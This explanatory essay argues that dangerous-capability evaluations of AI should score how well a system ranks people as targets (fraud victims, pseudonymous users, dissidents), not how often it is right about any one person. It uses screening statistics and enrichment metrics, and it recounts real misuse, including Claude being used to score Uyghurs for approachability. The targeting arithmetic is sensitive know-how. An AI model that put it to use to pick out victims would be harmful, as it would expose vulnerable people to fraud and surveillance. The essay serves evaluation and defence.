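# Evaluating AI inference that is unreliable about individuals but useful for targeting populations

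## Unreliable about one person, useful across a population

AI systems can infer things about people that they never stated, such as their politics, the real name behind their pseudonym, the town they live in or how easily a stranger could cheat them. Many of these inferences are weak, and any single one is usually wrong. They can still be very useful to someone who has records on a large population, wants to find only a small part of it, and doesn't mind being wrong about most of the people they target.

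Suppose a fraudster has a stolen customer file with 100,000 names. One hundred of those customers would hand over their savings to a caller posing as their bank, but he does not know which, and he has time for only 1,000 calls. If he dials at random, he should reach about one of the hundred. Now suppose he has an AI system read each customer's messages and purchases and rank everyone by how gullible they seem, and 20 of the hundred are in the top 1,000. If he calls those 1,000 people, the system will have been wrong about 98% of them, but he will still reach about 20 times as many victims as he would by dialing at random.

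That list is useful to the fraudster even though 49 in 50 of the names on it are wrong. An evaluator who checked the names one at a time might well conclude that the system cannot do the task.

### What evaluators test for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Large AI companies include these tests in their stated plans for managing risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that itself evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. A company usually starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. It then names the level of capability that would open that path,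 tests whether the AI model is near it, and adds security measures or restrictions on use if it is. Several of the policies also commit the company to drawing out everything the AI model can do during the test, because underestimating its capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

Whether the model can do a harmful thing is only part of what an evaluator needs to know, since the attacker might have managed without it. "Uplift" is the usual word for the difference the model makes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose to measure it as a ratio:

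U = HAI / H

Here H is how well people do a task with search engines and other ordinary resources, and HAI is how well they do it with the model's help. A U of 1 means the model added nothing. They also ask for a separate condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. They object that static benchmarks don't include a human user, and that red-teamers, who deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, tend to stop once the harmful text appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

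*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which describes the same idea more plainly as giving one group access to the model, withholding it from another, and comparing what the two can do. But organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The first thing to check about an uplift figure is therefore what the comparison was against.

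The factor of twenty compares the AI system's list with random dialling, but a competent fraudster does not dial at random. If he could have reached five victims in 1,000 calls by starting with the oldest customers, his baseline is five. The AI system's list reaches 20 victims in the same number of calls, so its targeting uplift is 15 victims and U is 4 rather than 20. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U, which occurs when the unaided person scores zero, as a flag that the model has created a wholly new capability. That case should be uncommon in targeting, because even random dialling finds a victim if the list is long enough.

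### What there is to infer

The inferences that would help an attacker concern traits, identity, location and vulnerability. The categories overlap, and a single operation may use all of them.

Work on inferring personal traits with language models goes back at least to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), which had models read real Reddit profiles and guess attributes such as location, income and sex. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that does a similar job and also cites the posts behind each guess. Both papers report how often the guesses are right, but that doesn't show whether a model's more confident guesses are more accurate, which matters to anyone working down a list ranked by confidence.

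Inferring identity means linking a pseudonymous account to a named person, or to another account of the same person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) treat this as a matching problem in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. The attacker has one profile and a large pool of candidates, and either names a best match or abstains. A confidence score for each match lets the attacker act on the strongest ones and drop the rest. Lermen and colleagues observe that a skilled investigator would also recognise the signals their models use, but finding those signals now takes less effort.

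The AI company Anthropic built tests in which models work out where a photograph was taken, or where a Twitter user lives from a week of posts. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) scores the guesses by their distance from the true location and by the share that fall within a kilometre of it. It also includes a task closer to the fraudster's, in which a model is given simulated social media content from two fictional protest movements and has to link the accounts that belong to one person, then sort the people into categories of interest to an investigator.

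Vulnerability to fraud or coercion is the hardest of these to study openly, and some of the clearest material comes from actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes an operation aligned with the Chinese government that gathered chatter from over 100 WhatsApp groups and used Anthropic's model Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria. The operators wanted people who were under financial stress, separated from family or disillusioned with their cause, and they had Claude score candidates for how approachable they seemed. An earlier Anthropic threat report (2025) describes a user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who fed Claude browsing records stolen from infected computers to build behavioural profiles and decide which victims to pursue. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) anticipates malware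 that picks out which of an infected machine's contacts look most susceptible to phishing, where existing malware might simply write to the most recent ones. These accounts are good evidence that attackers want such rankings but much weaker evidence that the rankings work, since an operator's request for a vulnerability score does not show how often the score was right.

### Counting hits and misses

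Every measure of a ranked list starts from a score, the number a system gives each person. A higher score means the person is more likely to have the trait sought. The score only has to put people in order, so it need not be a probability. The fraudster sorts his file by score and sets a cutoff at the number of calls he can make, which splits the 100,000 customers as follows. "Persons sought" are those who would hand over their savings.

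| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons sought | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 98,920 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population who are persons sought, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of people on the list who are persons sought, 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of all persons sought who are on the list, 20 in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else who is on the list, 980 in 99,900, or just under 1%. The system is therefore wrong about 98% of the people it lists, but it lists fewer than 1% of the people it should leave out. These percentages differ because the first is a share of the 1,000 people listed and the second is a share of the 99,900 people who are not sought.

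Accuracy, the figure people tend to ask for, is the share of all 100,000 customers whom the system classifies correctly. Here that is 20 plus 98,920, or 98.94%. A system that puts nobody on the list is wrong only about the 100 people sought, so its accuracy is 99.9%. It scores higher than the system that found 20 victims, even though it finds no one. The same thing happens wherever the trait is rare, because most of the people counted in the accuracy figure don't have it.

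Other common measures are less misleading, but they also need care. Anthropic grades its sorting task by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fraudster's list would get an F1 of about 0.04, which looks like failure. Precision depends heavily on who is in the test. Suppose an evaluator tried the same system on a sample of 100 persons sought and 100 others. With recall and the false positive rate unchanged, it would list 20 of the persons sought and about one of the others, so precision would be near 95% instead of 2%. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that, in account matching, when few of the accounts under study have any true match in the pool, a guess is probably false before the attacker has looked at any evidence. Most of their experiments assume that every account has a match, which is the best case for the attacker, and they vary that assumption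 separately.

All of these counts change when the line moves. If the fraudster hired help and made 10,000 calls, he might reach 55 of the hundred. Recall would rise to 55%, the false positive rate would rise to about 10%, and precision would drop to roughly half a percent. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible position of the line gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A system that guesses at random flags both groups at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the group being sought scores higher than a randomly chosen person outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

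The lie detector is a real example. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) plotted results from 52 laboratory datasets in this way. They lay clearly above the diagonal, with a median area of 0.86, so polygraph charts do carry information about deception. The Council still advised the US government not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees for spies. The test was too inaccurate for that use, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). An agency that screens its own staff has to live with the loyal people it wrongly suspects, while a fraudster who picks the wrong target only wastes a phone call. An instrument can therefore be unfit for a responsible user but good enough for an irresponsible one, and an evaluation that uses the responsible user's standard will tend to pass systems that should cause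 concern.

### Three meanings of "strong in aggregate"

People sometimes say that a system performs poorly on individuals but is strong in aggregate. "Strong in aggregate" can mean three different claims, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

The fraudster benefits from ranking because his system separates people just well enough that the top of the list has a higher share of the people he wants than the population does, so he can reach more of them with a small number of calls. Fairly crude output can be enough for this. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, a surveillance vendor gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every finding. An operator could sort by those ratings and act on the highest-rated findings, even if the lower-rated ones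 were mostly noise. This works only if higher-rated findings are more often correct, which an evaluator can test.

An attacker who can make many cheap attempts does not need to rank targets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce n × p successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, 500 attempts yield about five successes and a 99% chance of at least one. A network of fake dating apps in the same Anthropic report worked more or less this way. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people. Because the AI labour was so cheap, the operators had little need to work out beforehand which users would pay.

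Estimates about groups involve picking nobody. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of a party's supporters and wrongly labels 30% of everyone else as supporters too. It is a poor guide to any one citizen. If it labels 39% of a city as supporters, though, an analyst who knows its error rates can solve for the true share s:

0.39 = 0.60 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s)

The estimate for the city is 30%, which is right if the error rates measured elsewhere hold there, even though more than half of the individual "supporter" labels are wrong. The same labels can be used to report on a population's opinions and to produce a list of names. The surveillance vendor's system also had both uses. It sorted people by location and loyalty, and it produced briefings with sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality.

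Of the three, only ranking exposes particular people to an attacker who lacked the resources to go after everybody, and it is the hardest to grade. For repetition, an evaluator can report the cost per success, and for group estimates, the size of the error. For the fraudster's list, an evaluator could truthfully report that the system is 98.9% accurate, that it is wrong about 98% of the people it names, that it finds a fifth of the potential victims, or that it found 15 more of them than the fraudster would have reached unaided. An AUC would also be a fair summary, although it averages over the whole ordering, including tens of thousands of people he will never call. These figures would give readers very different ideas of the danger, so it matters which one an evaluator reports.

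## How a weak score can still rank a population

A simple statistical model explains how the fraudster's list could be wrong about almost everyone on it and still beat random dialling twentyfold. An evaluator can also use it to estimate what a score of a given strength will yield from a population of a given size. Researchers in medical screening have used the model for decades, mostly to show that a promising test is worse than it looks.

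### Two bell curves

Suppose a system gives everyone in a population a score. The scores of people without the trait form a bell curve, or normal distribution. The scores of people with the trait form another, with the same spread but a somewhat higher average. Let m be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average. If m is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. If m is 1, the curves still overlap heavily, and about one in six people without the trait score higher than the average person with it.

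Only the distances between scores matter, so we can set the average score for people without the trait to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The average score for people with the trait is then m.

To find the AUC, pick one person sought and one other person at random, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference averages m. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, add up when one independent quantity is subtracted from another, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The difference also follows a bell curve, and the chance that it is above zero is

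AUC = Φ(m/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With m = 1, the AUC is about 0.76.

Recall takes one more step. Choose a false positive rate f, and let z be the cutoff that leaves a share f of the people without the trait above it. For f = 5%, z is 1.645, and for f = 0.1% it is 3.09. Persons sought average m rather than 0, so the same cutoff is only z − m standard deviations above their average, and

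recall at false positive rate f = 1 − Φ(z − m)

With m = 1, recall is 26% at a 5% false positive rate and 1.8% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

An evaluator can also use the formulas in reverse to estimate m from a test's results. The fraudster's list included 20% of the victims and just under 1% of everyone else, which implies an m of about 1.5. The polygraph's median AUC of 0.86 in laboratory studies implies roughly the same value.

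### A million people, a thousand of them sought

Suppose an attacker seeks 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000, the same 0.1% base rate as in the fraudster's file, and has a score with m = 1. If he picks 1,000 people at random, he can expect to find one person he seeks. If he takes the 1,000 highest scorers instead, his cutoff is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average for people without the trait, and the list includes about 18 of the people he seeks and 982 of the 999,000 others. With a list of 10,000, he would find about 92, compared with 10 by chance.

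| m | AUC | Persons sought in the top 1,000 | Persons sought in the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.50 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 5 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 18 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 129 | 367 |

These numbers are averages calculated from the formulas, not study results. Actual counts would vary a little by chance, so a list expected to hold 18 persons sought would often hold 14 or 22. A score with m = 0.5 is very weak evidence about any one person, but the top 1,000 still holds about five times as many persons sought as a random thousand.

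The gain is largest at the very top. With m = 1, persons sought are 18 times as common in the top 1,000 as in the whole population, but only nine times as common in the top 10,000. Drug researchers call this multiple the enrichment factor. It is larger at the top because, although few people of either kind score very high, the curve for everyone else thins out faster than the curve for persons sought. At a score of x, the curve for persons sought is e^(mx − m²/2) times as high as the other curve, a multiple that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. With m = 1, this ratio is about 0.6 at a score of 0, 4.5 at a score of 2 and 13 at a score of 3.1, and each further standard deviation multiplies it by about 2.7.

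The likelihood ratio also shows why an evaluator who asks yes-or-no questions can miss a score's usefulness for ranking. Before scoring, the odds that a given person is one of those sought are 1 to 999. The score has to multiply those odds by 999 before "yes" becomes the better answer, which requires a score of 7.4 when m = 1. The highest score among a million people will usually be around 4.8, and even that person has only about a 7% chance of being one of those sought. A well-calibrated system that named people only when it thought them more likely than not to have the trait would therefore name nobody, and its recall would be zero. With m = 2, it would name about 11 people in the million and be right about 7 of them, while the 1,000 people with the highest scores would include 129 of those sought.

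### How screening medicine measures a score

Medical screening is structured like the fraudster's problem. A health service tests many people who feel well, most of whom are well, and follows up those whose results pass a cutoff. To compare tests, researchers often fix the false positive rate at 5% and report the recall, which they call the detection rate. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores in the prevention of disease*, Hingorani (2025) treats a detection rate of 15% as poor and 80% as good. Reaching 80% takes an m of about 2.5, or an AUC of 0.96. A score with m = 1 has a detection rate of 26%, and one with m = 2 has 64%. With either score, an attacker would find many times more targets than by chance, even though neither reaches the 80% that Hingorani treats as good.

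The detection rate doesn't account for the base rate, so researchers also report the odds of being affected given a positive result, which is precision expressed as odds. They calculate it by multiplying the background odds by the detection rate and dividing by the false positive rate. In the million-person example with m = 1, a positive result at the 5% cutoff multiplies the odds by 26/5, or about 5.2, raising them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 190. Old (2023), in *Combining genetic and non-genetic risk factors to predict disease*, asks researchers to report the detection rate, the false positive rate and these odds together. He objects that the concordance index, a close relative of the AUC, combines the detection and false positive rates into one figure, so readers can't see either.

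The number needed to screen has more than one meaning. In tuberculosis work it can be the number of people tested for each case found. *Early detection of tuberculosis through community-based active case finding in Cambodia* reports that 33,631 people with suspected disease had chest X-rays and 885 had positive sputum tests, or 38 screened per case. In prevention it can mean the number tested for each illness prevented, which is usually much larger because treatment doesn't always work. For each person sought who appears in his top 1,000, an attacker with the m = 1 score has to score about 55,000 people but act on only about 55. If an AI system does the scoring cheaply, the number he has to act on matters more to him.

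Researchers often overestimate a test because they have seen a strong statistical association. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost explained the mistake in a 1999 paper in the British Medical Journal, which Noble and Bourret (2026) quote at length in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*. Studies of the causes of a disease usually compare people at opposite ends of a risk factor, such as the top and bottom fifths. That comparison leaves out the middle, which contains most people, including most of those who will fall ill. A screening test has to separate the ill from everyone else, including people in the middle. Wald and his colleagues calculated that even if the odds of disease were 200 times higher in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, a test based on that factor would detect no more than about 56% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. By the same arithmetic, the m = 1 score has odds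 about 17 times higher in its top fifth than in its bottom fifth, which most epidemiologists would consider a strong association, but it misses 74% of cases at the same false positive rate.

The same thing happens with a marker that people either have or lack. Suppose 10% of healthy people have it, or odds of 1 to 9. If the marker triples the odds of disease, the odds of having it among people who fall ill are 3 to 9, so only 25% of them have it. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) uses this example to argue that a marker with an odds ratio of 3 classifies people very poorly, although an association of that size can be important evidence about causes.

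### The dispute over polygenic scores

Polygenic scores provide a large test of these ideas. Each score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants, sometimes millions, and is meant to estimate a person's inherited risk of one disease. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) used the two-bell-curve model to convert published statistics for 926 scores in a public catalogue, covering 310 diseases, into detection rates. At a 5% false positive rate, the median detection rate was 11%, so a typical score missed 89% of the people who became ill.

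For coronary artery disease, the median detection rate was 12% at a 5% false positive rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 12/5, or 2.4. At age 50, this raises the odds of developing the disease within ten years from about 1:19 to about 1:8. For breast cancer, a positive result raised the odds from 1:41 to 1:21. A stricter cutoff selected a higher-risk group but detected fewer cases. At a 1% false positive rate, the heart disease score detected only 3% of cases. The top 2.5% of scorers, whose odds were 1:7, accounted for only 7% of heart disease cases. Far more cases came from people with near-average scores because there are so many of them, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox.

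Hingorani and colleagues also asked what the scores would add to the risk factors doctors already use. They reanalysed a study of who should receive statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Among 100,000 people, prescribing statins based on those risk factors would prevent 957 heart attacks and strokes, and adding polygenic scores would raise that to 974. The health service would have to genotype 5,882 people to prevent each extra heart attack or stroke. Giving statins to all 100,000 would prevent 1,600.

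Two years later Hingorani went further and concluded that the scores have no value in preventing disease. He argued that newer scores had not helped much. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers improved a well-known heart score with data from more than a million people, and by his calculation its detection rate rose from 11% to 14%. He also described a modelling study of British women in their forties, in which the fifth with the highest breast cancer scores would have 2,811 of the 7,533 cancers that arise each year in that age group, nearly twice their share. But screening the oldest fifth instead would find about as many extra cancers without any DNA tests.

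Defenders of the scores mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute whether it measures the right thing. Several replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on polygenic risk scores*, collected when the 2023 paper came out. Gilean McVean, a co-founder of Genomics plc, which sells such scores, said that they are not diagnostic tests and that nobody had judged existing heart-risk calculators that way. He wants doctors to use them earlier, to decide who should start screening young or take statins. Michael Inouye and Sam Lambert, who lead the catalogue that Hingorani and colleagues used, objected that the paper modelled a single round of breast screening, while other studies vary when screening starts and how often, and do find benefits. James Ware, who studies heart genetics, thought the analysis sound but pointed out that the cost per event prevented depends on the cost of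 genotyping. If a person's genome is already on file, even a modest improvement may be worthwhile because it is nearly free.

Old had already rejected one version of the defence, calling a weak test "risk stratification" instead of screening. He argued that sorting people into bands doesn't create information, and that the bands still have detection and false positive rates. I think he is right about the information, but the value of a band also depends on what someone can do with it.

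The defenders' best evidence is BARCODE1, a trial in which researchers offered prostate cancer tests to men in the top 10% of polygenic scores. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the BARCODE1 trial*, the trial found significant cancers that current practice would have missed. Inouye called it the strongest evidence yet for using a polygenic score in prostate screening. Dusko Ilic, who had been sceptical in 2023, noted that there was still no direct evidence of fewer deaths and that the volunteers were all of European ancestry.

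Roberts, Flaum and Evans (2025) say in *Clinical implementation of polygenic risk scores* that risk is a continuum and that doctors' current criteria for extra screening are often simplistic and out of date. Critics replied in *Promises under pressure*, whose subtitle calls the scores' predictive power modest. The systematic review *Projected clinical utility of polygenic risk score-stratified cancer screening* describes the appeal of concentrating screening on people at higher risk, which would also spare others false alarms and needless procedures.

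*Polygenic scores and public health services* (Babb de Villiers, Mills and Wilson, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers, doctors, health service commissioners and ethicists from both sides of the debate. Most accepted that the scores improve prediction a little for some diseases. They disagreed about whether that was worth paying for, and much of the disagreement arose because they were judging different uses. Someone planning for a whole population will ask whether the money would prevent more illness if spent on everyone, while a doctor may only want to know whether the score should change a decision about one borderline patient.

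### Why a failed screening test can serve an attacker

Most objections to polygenic scores have less force when the user is an attacker, such as a fraudster choosing whom to call. A health service has to care about the cases it misses, but a fraudster with time for 1,000 calls doesn't, because he could not have called the other victims anyway. He can also move on from a false positive to the next name, while a health service has to follow it up. Those false positives accumulate across tests. Old warns that testing everyone for eight diseases, each at a 5% false positive rate, could give as many as 40% of people at least one false alarm.

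Hingorani and colleagues imagine 100,000 women aged 40, of whom 1,538 will develop breast cancer. A cutoff near the top of the score picks out 2,570 women, including 108 of the future cases. A doctor would consider this a bad result because the score misses 1,430 cases, or 93%. But 2,570 women chosen at random would include only about 40 future cases. For someone trying to include as many future cases as possible in a list of that size, the score is 2.7 times as good as chance.

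Shorter lists appear to contain an even higher share of future patients. Suppose someone has the heart scores of a million 50-year-olds, 50,000 of whom will develop coronary disease within ten years, and selects the 1,000 highest scorers. The curves that Hingorani and colleagues estimate for heart disease are about 0.48 standard deviations apart. If those curves are accurate even for the highest scores, the list would include nearly 200 future patients, compared with 50 by chance, even though the score's detection rate is only 12%.

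Hingorani and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that picking out a small high-risk group might be justified when an intervention is expensive, scarce or harmful. Statins are cheap and fairly safe, so a health service can give them to almost everyone. A fraudster comes close to fitting the exception because his time on the phone is scarce and he cannot call a million people. He is also in the position Ware described, where the data are already on file and using them costs little.

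Another weakness of polygenic scores is that different scores for the same disease can perform equally well on a population and disagree completely about a person. Hingorani describes a study that compared 46 heart scores in 170,000 people. All of them had detection rates between 6% and 10%, but one person could be at the 5th centile on one score and the 95th on another. PHG Foundation's *The polygenic score paradox* reports that one in five people were in the top 5% on at least one score and the bottom 5% on another. This matters a great deal to patients, who need to know which score to believe. It hardly matters to an attacker, who can use either score because two lists with few names in common may still contain the same number of the people sought. Similarly, if an AI system gives the same person very different ratings on different runs, an evaluator has learned that it is unreliable about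 that person, but not yet whether its lists are any good.

The comparison with age still applies, though. The breast cancer score did almost twice as well as chance but added very little to a list made from dates of birth. A fraudster's AI system could likewise beat random dialling by a wide margin and still be no better than calling the oldest customers first. Some attackers also need better coverage or fewer mistakes than the fraudster. For example, a state that wants to find every member of a movement will not be satisfied with 18 in 1,000.

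### Where the model breaks

The top 1,000 of a million people are the highest-scoring 0.1%, and the calculations assume that both bell curves keep their shape that far out. There is some reason to expect this of polygenic scores, because they add up many small effects and such sums tend towards a bell curve. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system's rating of how gullible someone seems. Fairly small departures from the assumed curves can change the top of the list a great deal while barely changing the AUC, as these calculations for the same million-person population show.

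| Change to the model | AUC | Persons sought in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None: equal bell curves, m = 1 | 0.76 | 18 |
| Persons sought have scores spread 20% more widely | 0.74 | 40 |
| Persons sought have scores spread 20% less widely | 0.78 | 4 or 5 |
| One in 200 of the other people averages 2 standard deviations higher than the rest | 0.76 | 11 |
| 50 persons sought average 5 standard deviations higher; the other 950 look like everyone else | 0.52 | 49 |

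If the scores of the people being sought are more spread out than everyone else's, more of those people reach the top of the ranking, and the list improves even though the AUC falls slightly. A small group of lookalikes makes the list worse. For example, a system that rates gullibility from people's messages might give high scores to customers who write trustingly to their friends but would never send money to a stranger. If only 5,000 of the million customers are like this, they barely affect the AUC but take up about half of the top 1,000.

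The last row may be the most relevant to AI systems that read what people post. Most people's posts reveal nothing useful, but a few show that their author is one of the persons sought. A system that spotted only those few would have an AUC close to chance, yet it would put 49 persons sought in the top 1,000, far more than the m = 1 score does.

The form of the score also matters. Suppose the m = 1 system rates people only "high", "medium" or "low", and about 5% are rated "high". The attacker then has some 50,000 names and no way to order them. If he picks 1,000 of them at random, he will find about five of the people he is looking for instead of 18, although the system may have had the information to do better. An evaluator who asks for coarse ratings could underestimate the system for the same reason.

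Genetics also has evidence that rare, extreme cases can be harder to find than the model predicts. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 measured traits, such as height and haemoglobin level, in a large British database. If the same common DNA variants explained the whole range of a trait, people with more extreme values would have steadily more extreme polygenic scores. For 68 of the 74 traits, that pattern failed in at least one tail. Usually, people with extreme values had scores closer to average than expected. The researchers attribute much of this to rare variants with large effects, which the scores leave out.

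They then tested how this affects prediction by treating people in the highest 1% on one blood measurement as if they had a disease. People in the top 5% of polygenic scores were expected to have 4.1 times the odds of being in that group as people with scores in the middle, but they had 1.8 times the odds. When the highest quarter were counted as diseased instead, the score performed well. The average gap between expected and actual scores also widened further into the tails, from about 0.01 standard deviations among the most extreme 10% to 0.33 among the most extreme 0.1%.

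This concerns the tail of the trait, while an attacker selects from the tail of the score, but the two overlap when he is looking for rare and extreme people. An evaluator might measure m on customers who are a little too trusting and apply it to the one in a thousand who would hand over their savings. If something else sets those people apart, such as a recent bereavement they don't mention in their messages, the attacker's list will be less accurate than predicted.

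Scores can also stop being informative near the top. In his comments on BARCODE1, Ilic noted that ranking men more finely within the top 10%, for example by separating the 90th centile from the 99th, did not significantly improve prediction. Under the model, finer ranking should have helped somewhat, but a trial with few men at the very top could easily miss the difference. It is better to count how many of the people sought are in the top 1,000 than to infer the number from an AUC, but at low base rates counting takes a very large sample.

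## Measuring the top of a ranked list

Drug researchers face the same problem as the fraudster, with molecules instead of customers. They look for a molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease. Catalogues list millions or billions of candidates, very few of which will bind, and a laboratory can usually afford to test only a few hundred. Researchers therefore start with a virtual screen, in which a program scores every molecule for how likely it is to bind, and then test the ones with the highest scores. *Virtual screening validated* describes a public collection of these screening campaigns against 11 proteins, in which one research group scored 6.3 billion molecules and tested 3,729, or about one in 1.7 million.

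Researchers can compare scoring programs without paying for laboratory work by mixing actives, molecules known to bind, with decoys, molecules presumed not to, and counting how many actives each program ranks near the top. Actives correspond to the people an attacker is seeking, decoys correspond to everyone else, and the number of molecules the laboratory can test corresponds to the attacker's list budget.

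### What the AUC leaves out

Researchers often report the AUC for these tests, but it depends very little on the top of the list. When the persons sought are rare, the AUC is almost exactly 1 minus their average position in the ranking, as a share of the population. The m = 1 score from the two-bell-curve model has an AUC of 0.76, so in a population of a million, the persons sought rank about 240,000th on average. Moving one of them from 600,000th to 590,000th raises the AUC exactly as much as moving another from 10,500th to 500th, but only the second move matters to an attacker who can act on 1,000 people.

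Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, called this the early recognition problem. They showed mathematically that the AUC and the average rank of the actives share a fault, so both are poor measures for comparing programs meant to put actives early in a list.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) reaches a similar result by looking at pairs that a model has put in the wrong order. Correcting any one of these pairs raises the AUC by the same amount. The area under a plot of precision against recall, or AUPRC, rises more when the corrected pair is among the high scores. The paper does not conclude that the AUC is the worse measure, because without a particular use in mind there is no reason to value some corrections above others. An attacker with 1,000 calls to make does have a reason to value corrections among the high scores more.

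### Counting within the list budget

The simplest remedy is to keep only the k highest scorers, where k is the attacker's list budget, and count how many of them are among the people sought. Call that count h, and let N be the size of the population and n the number of people sought in it. In the million-person example, N is 1,000,000 and n is 1,000. With the m = 1 score, h is 18 when k is 1,000 and 92 when k is 10,000.

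precision at k = h / k

Precision is 1.8% for the shorter list and 0.92% for the longer one. It can range from 0% to 100%, but a list with more names than there are people sought can't reach 100%.

recall at k = h / n

Recall is 1.8% for the shorter list and 9.2% for the longer one. It also runs from 0 to 1, but it can't reach 1 if the list is too short to hold everyone sought. Precision and recall are equal at 1,000 names only because k and n are equal there.

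enrichment factor = (h / k) / (n / N)

The enrichment factor is 18 for the shorter list and 9.2 for the longer one. A random list gives 1 on average, and possible values range from 0 to the smaller of N/n and N/k. Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017), in *The power metric*, describe the enrichment factor as probably the most used measure in virtual screening.

Truchon and Bayly objected that the enrichment factor ignores the order of names on either side of the cutoff. Someone ranked just below the cutoff counts the same as someone ranked last. This is a weakness when researchers compare programs without knowing how many molecules a laboratory will test. It matters much less for the fraudster, who will call all 1,000 people on his list, in any order, and nobody else.

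ROC enrichment = (h / n) / ((k − h) / (N − n))

ROC enrichment is recall divided by the false positive rate. Its minimum is 0, and it has no upper limit if a list contains no false positives. At a fixed false positive rate f, its maximum is 1/f. In the million-person example, it is 18.3 for the shorter list and 9.3 for the longer one. These values are close to the enrichment factors because almost everyone in the population is one of the "others".

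The two measures differ when the test sample has an artificial mix of victims and others. In the fraudster's customer file, both are about 20. In the test on 100 victims and 100 others, the ROC enrichment is still about 20, but the enrichment factor drops to 1.9. It can't exceed 2 in that test because half the sample are victims, so even a list made up entirely of victims would have only twice the sample's share. Privacy researchers avoid the same problem by reporting recall at a low false positive rate.

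ROC enrichment divides the true positive rate by the false positive rate, because subtracting one from the other can hide important differences between programs. Lopes and colleagues imagine 10,000 molecules, of which 100 are active. One program finds 90% of the actives with a false positive rate of 40%, and another finds 51% with a false positive rate of 1%. The difference between the two rates is 0.5 for both programs, but the first selects 4,050 molecules to get 90 actives, while the second selects 150 to get 51.

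### BEDROC and its weighting parameter

Truchon and Bayly proposed a measure with no cutoff at all, BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic. Each position in the ranking has a weight that shrinks with distance from the top:

weight at rank r = e^(−αr/N)

To calculate BEDROC, find the average weight W of the persons sought, then rescale it so that the worst possible order gives 0 and the best gives 1:

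BEDROC = (W − W_worst) / (W_best − W_worst)

The parameter α controls how quickly the weights shrink. If α is 20, the top 8% of the ranking carries 80% of the total weight. If α is 80.5, the value used in *Benchmark of four popular virtual screening programs*, the top 2% carries 80%. The m = 1 score has a BEDROC of about 0.23 when α is 20 and 0.10 when α is 80.5, compared with 0.05 and 0.01 for a random order.

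The choice of α can also decide which of two systems looks better. An example is the comparison between the m = 1 score and the earlier system that gives very high scores to 50 of the 1,000 people sought but cannot distinguish the other 950 from anyone else. These values are calculated from the model.

| | m = 1 score | 50 persons sought stand out |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Precision and recall at 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.9% |
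| Enrichment factor at 1,000 | 18 | 49 |
| ROC enrichment at 1,000 | 18 | 51 |
| BEDROC, α = 20 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| BEDROC, α = 80.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| BEDROC, α = 1,609 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An attacker who can target only 1,000 people would find almost three times as many of the people they want with the second system. The first system nevertheless scores higher on AUC and at the first two BEDROC settings. The second system scores higher on BEDROC once α is above roughly 200. An α of 1,609 puts 80% of the weight on the top 1,000 people.

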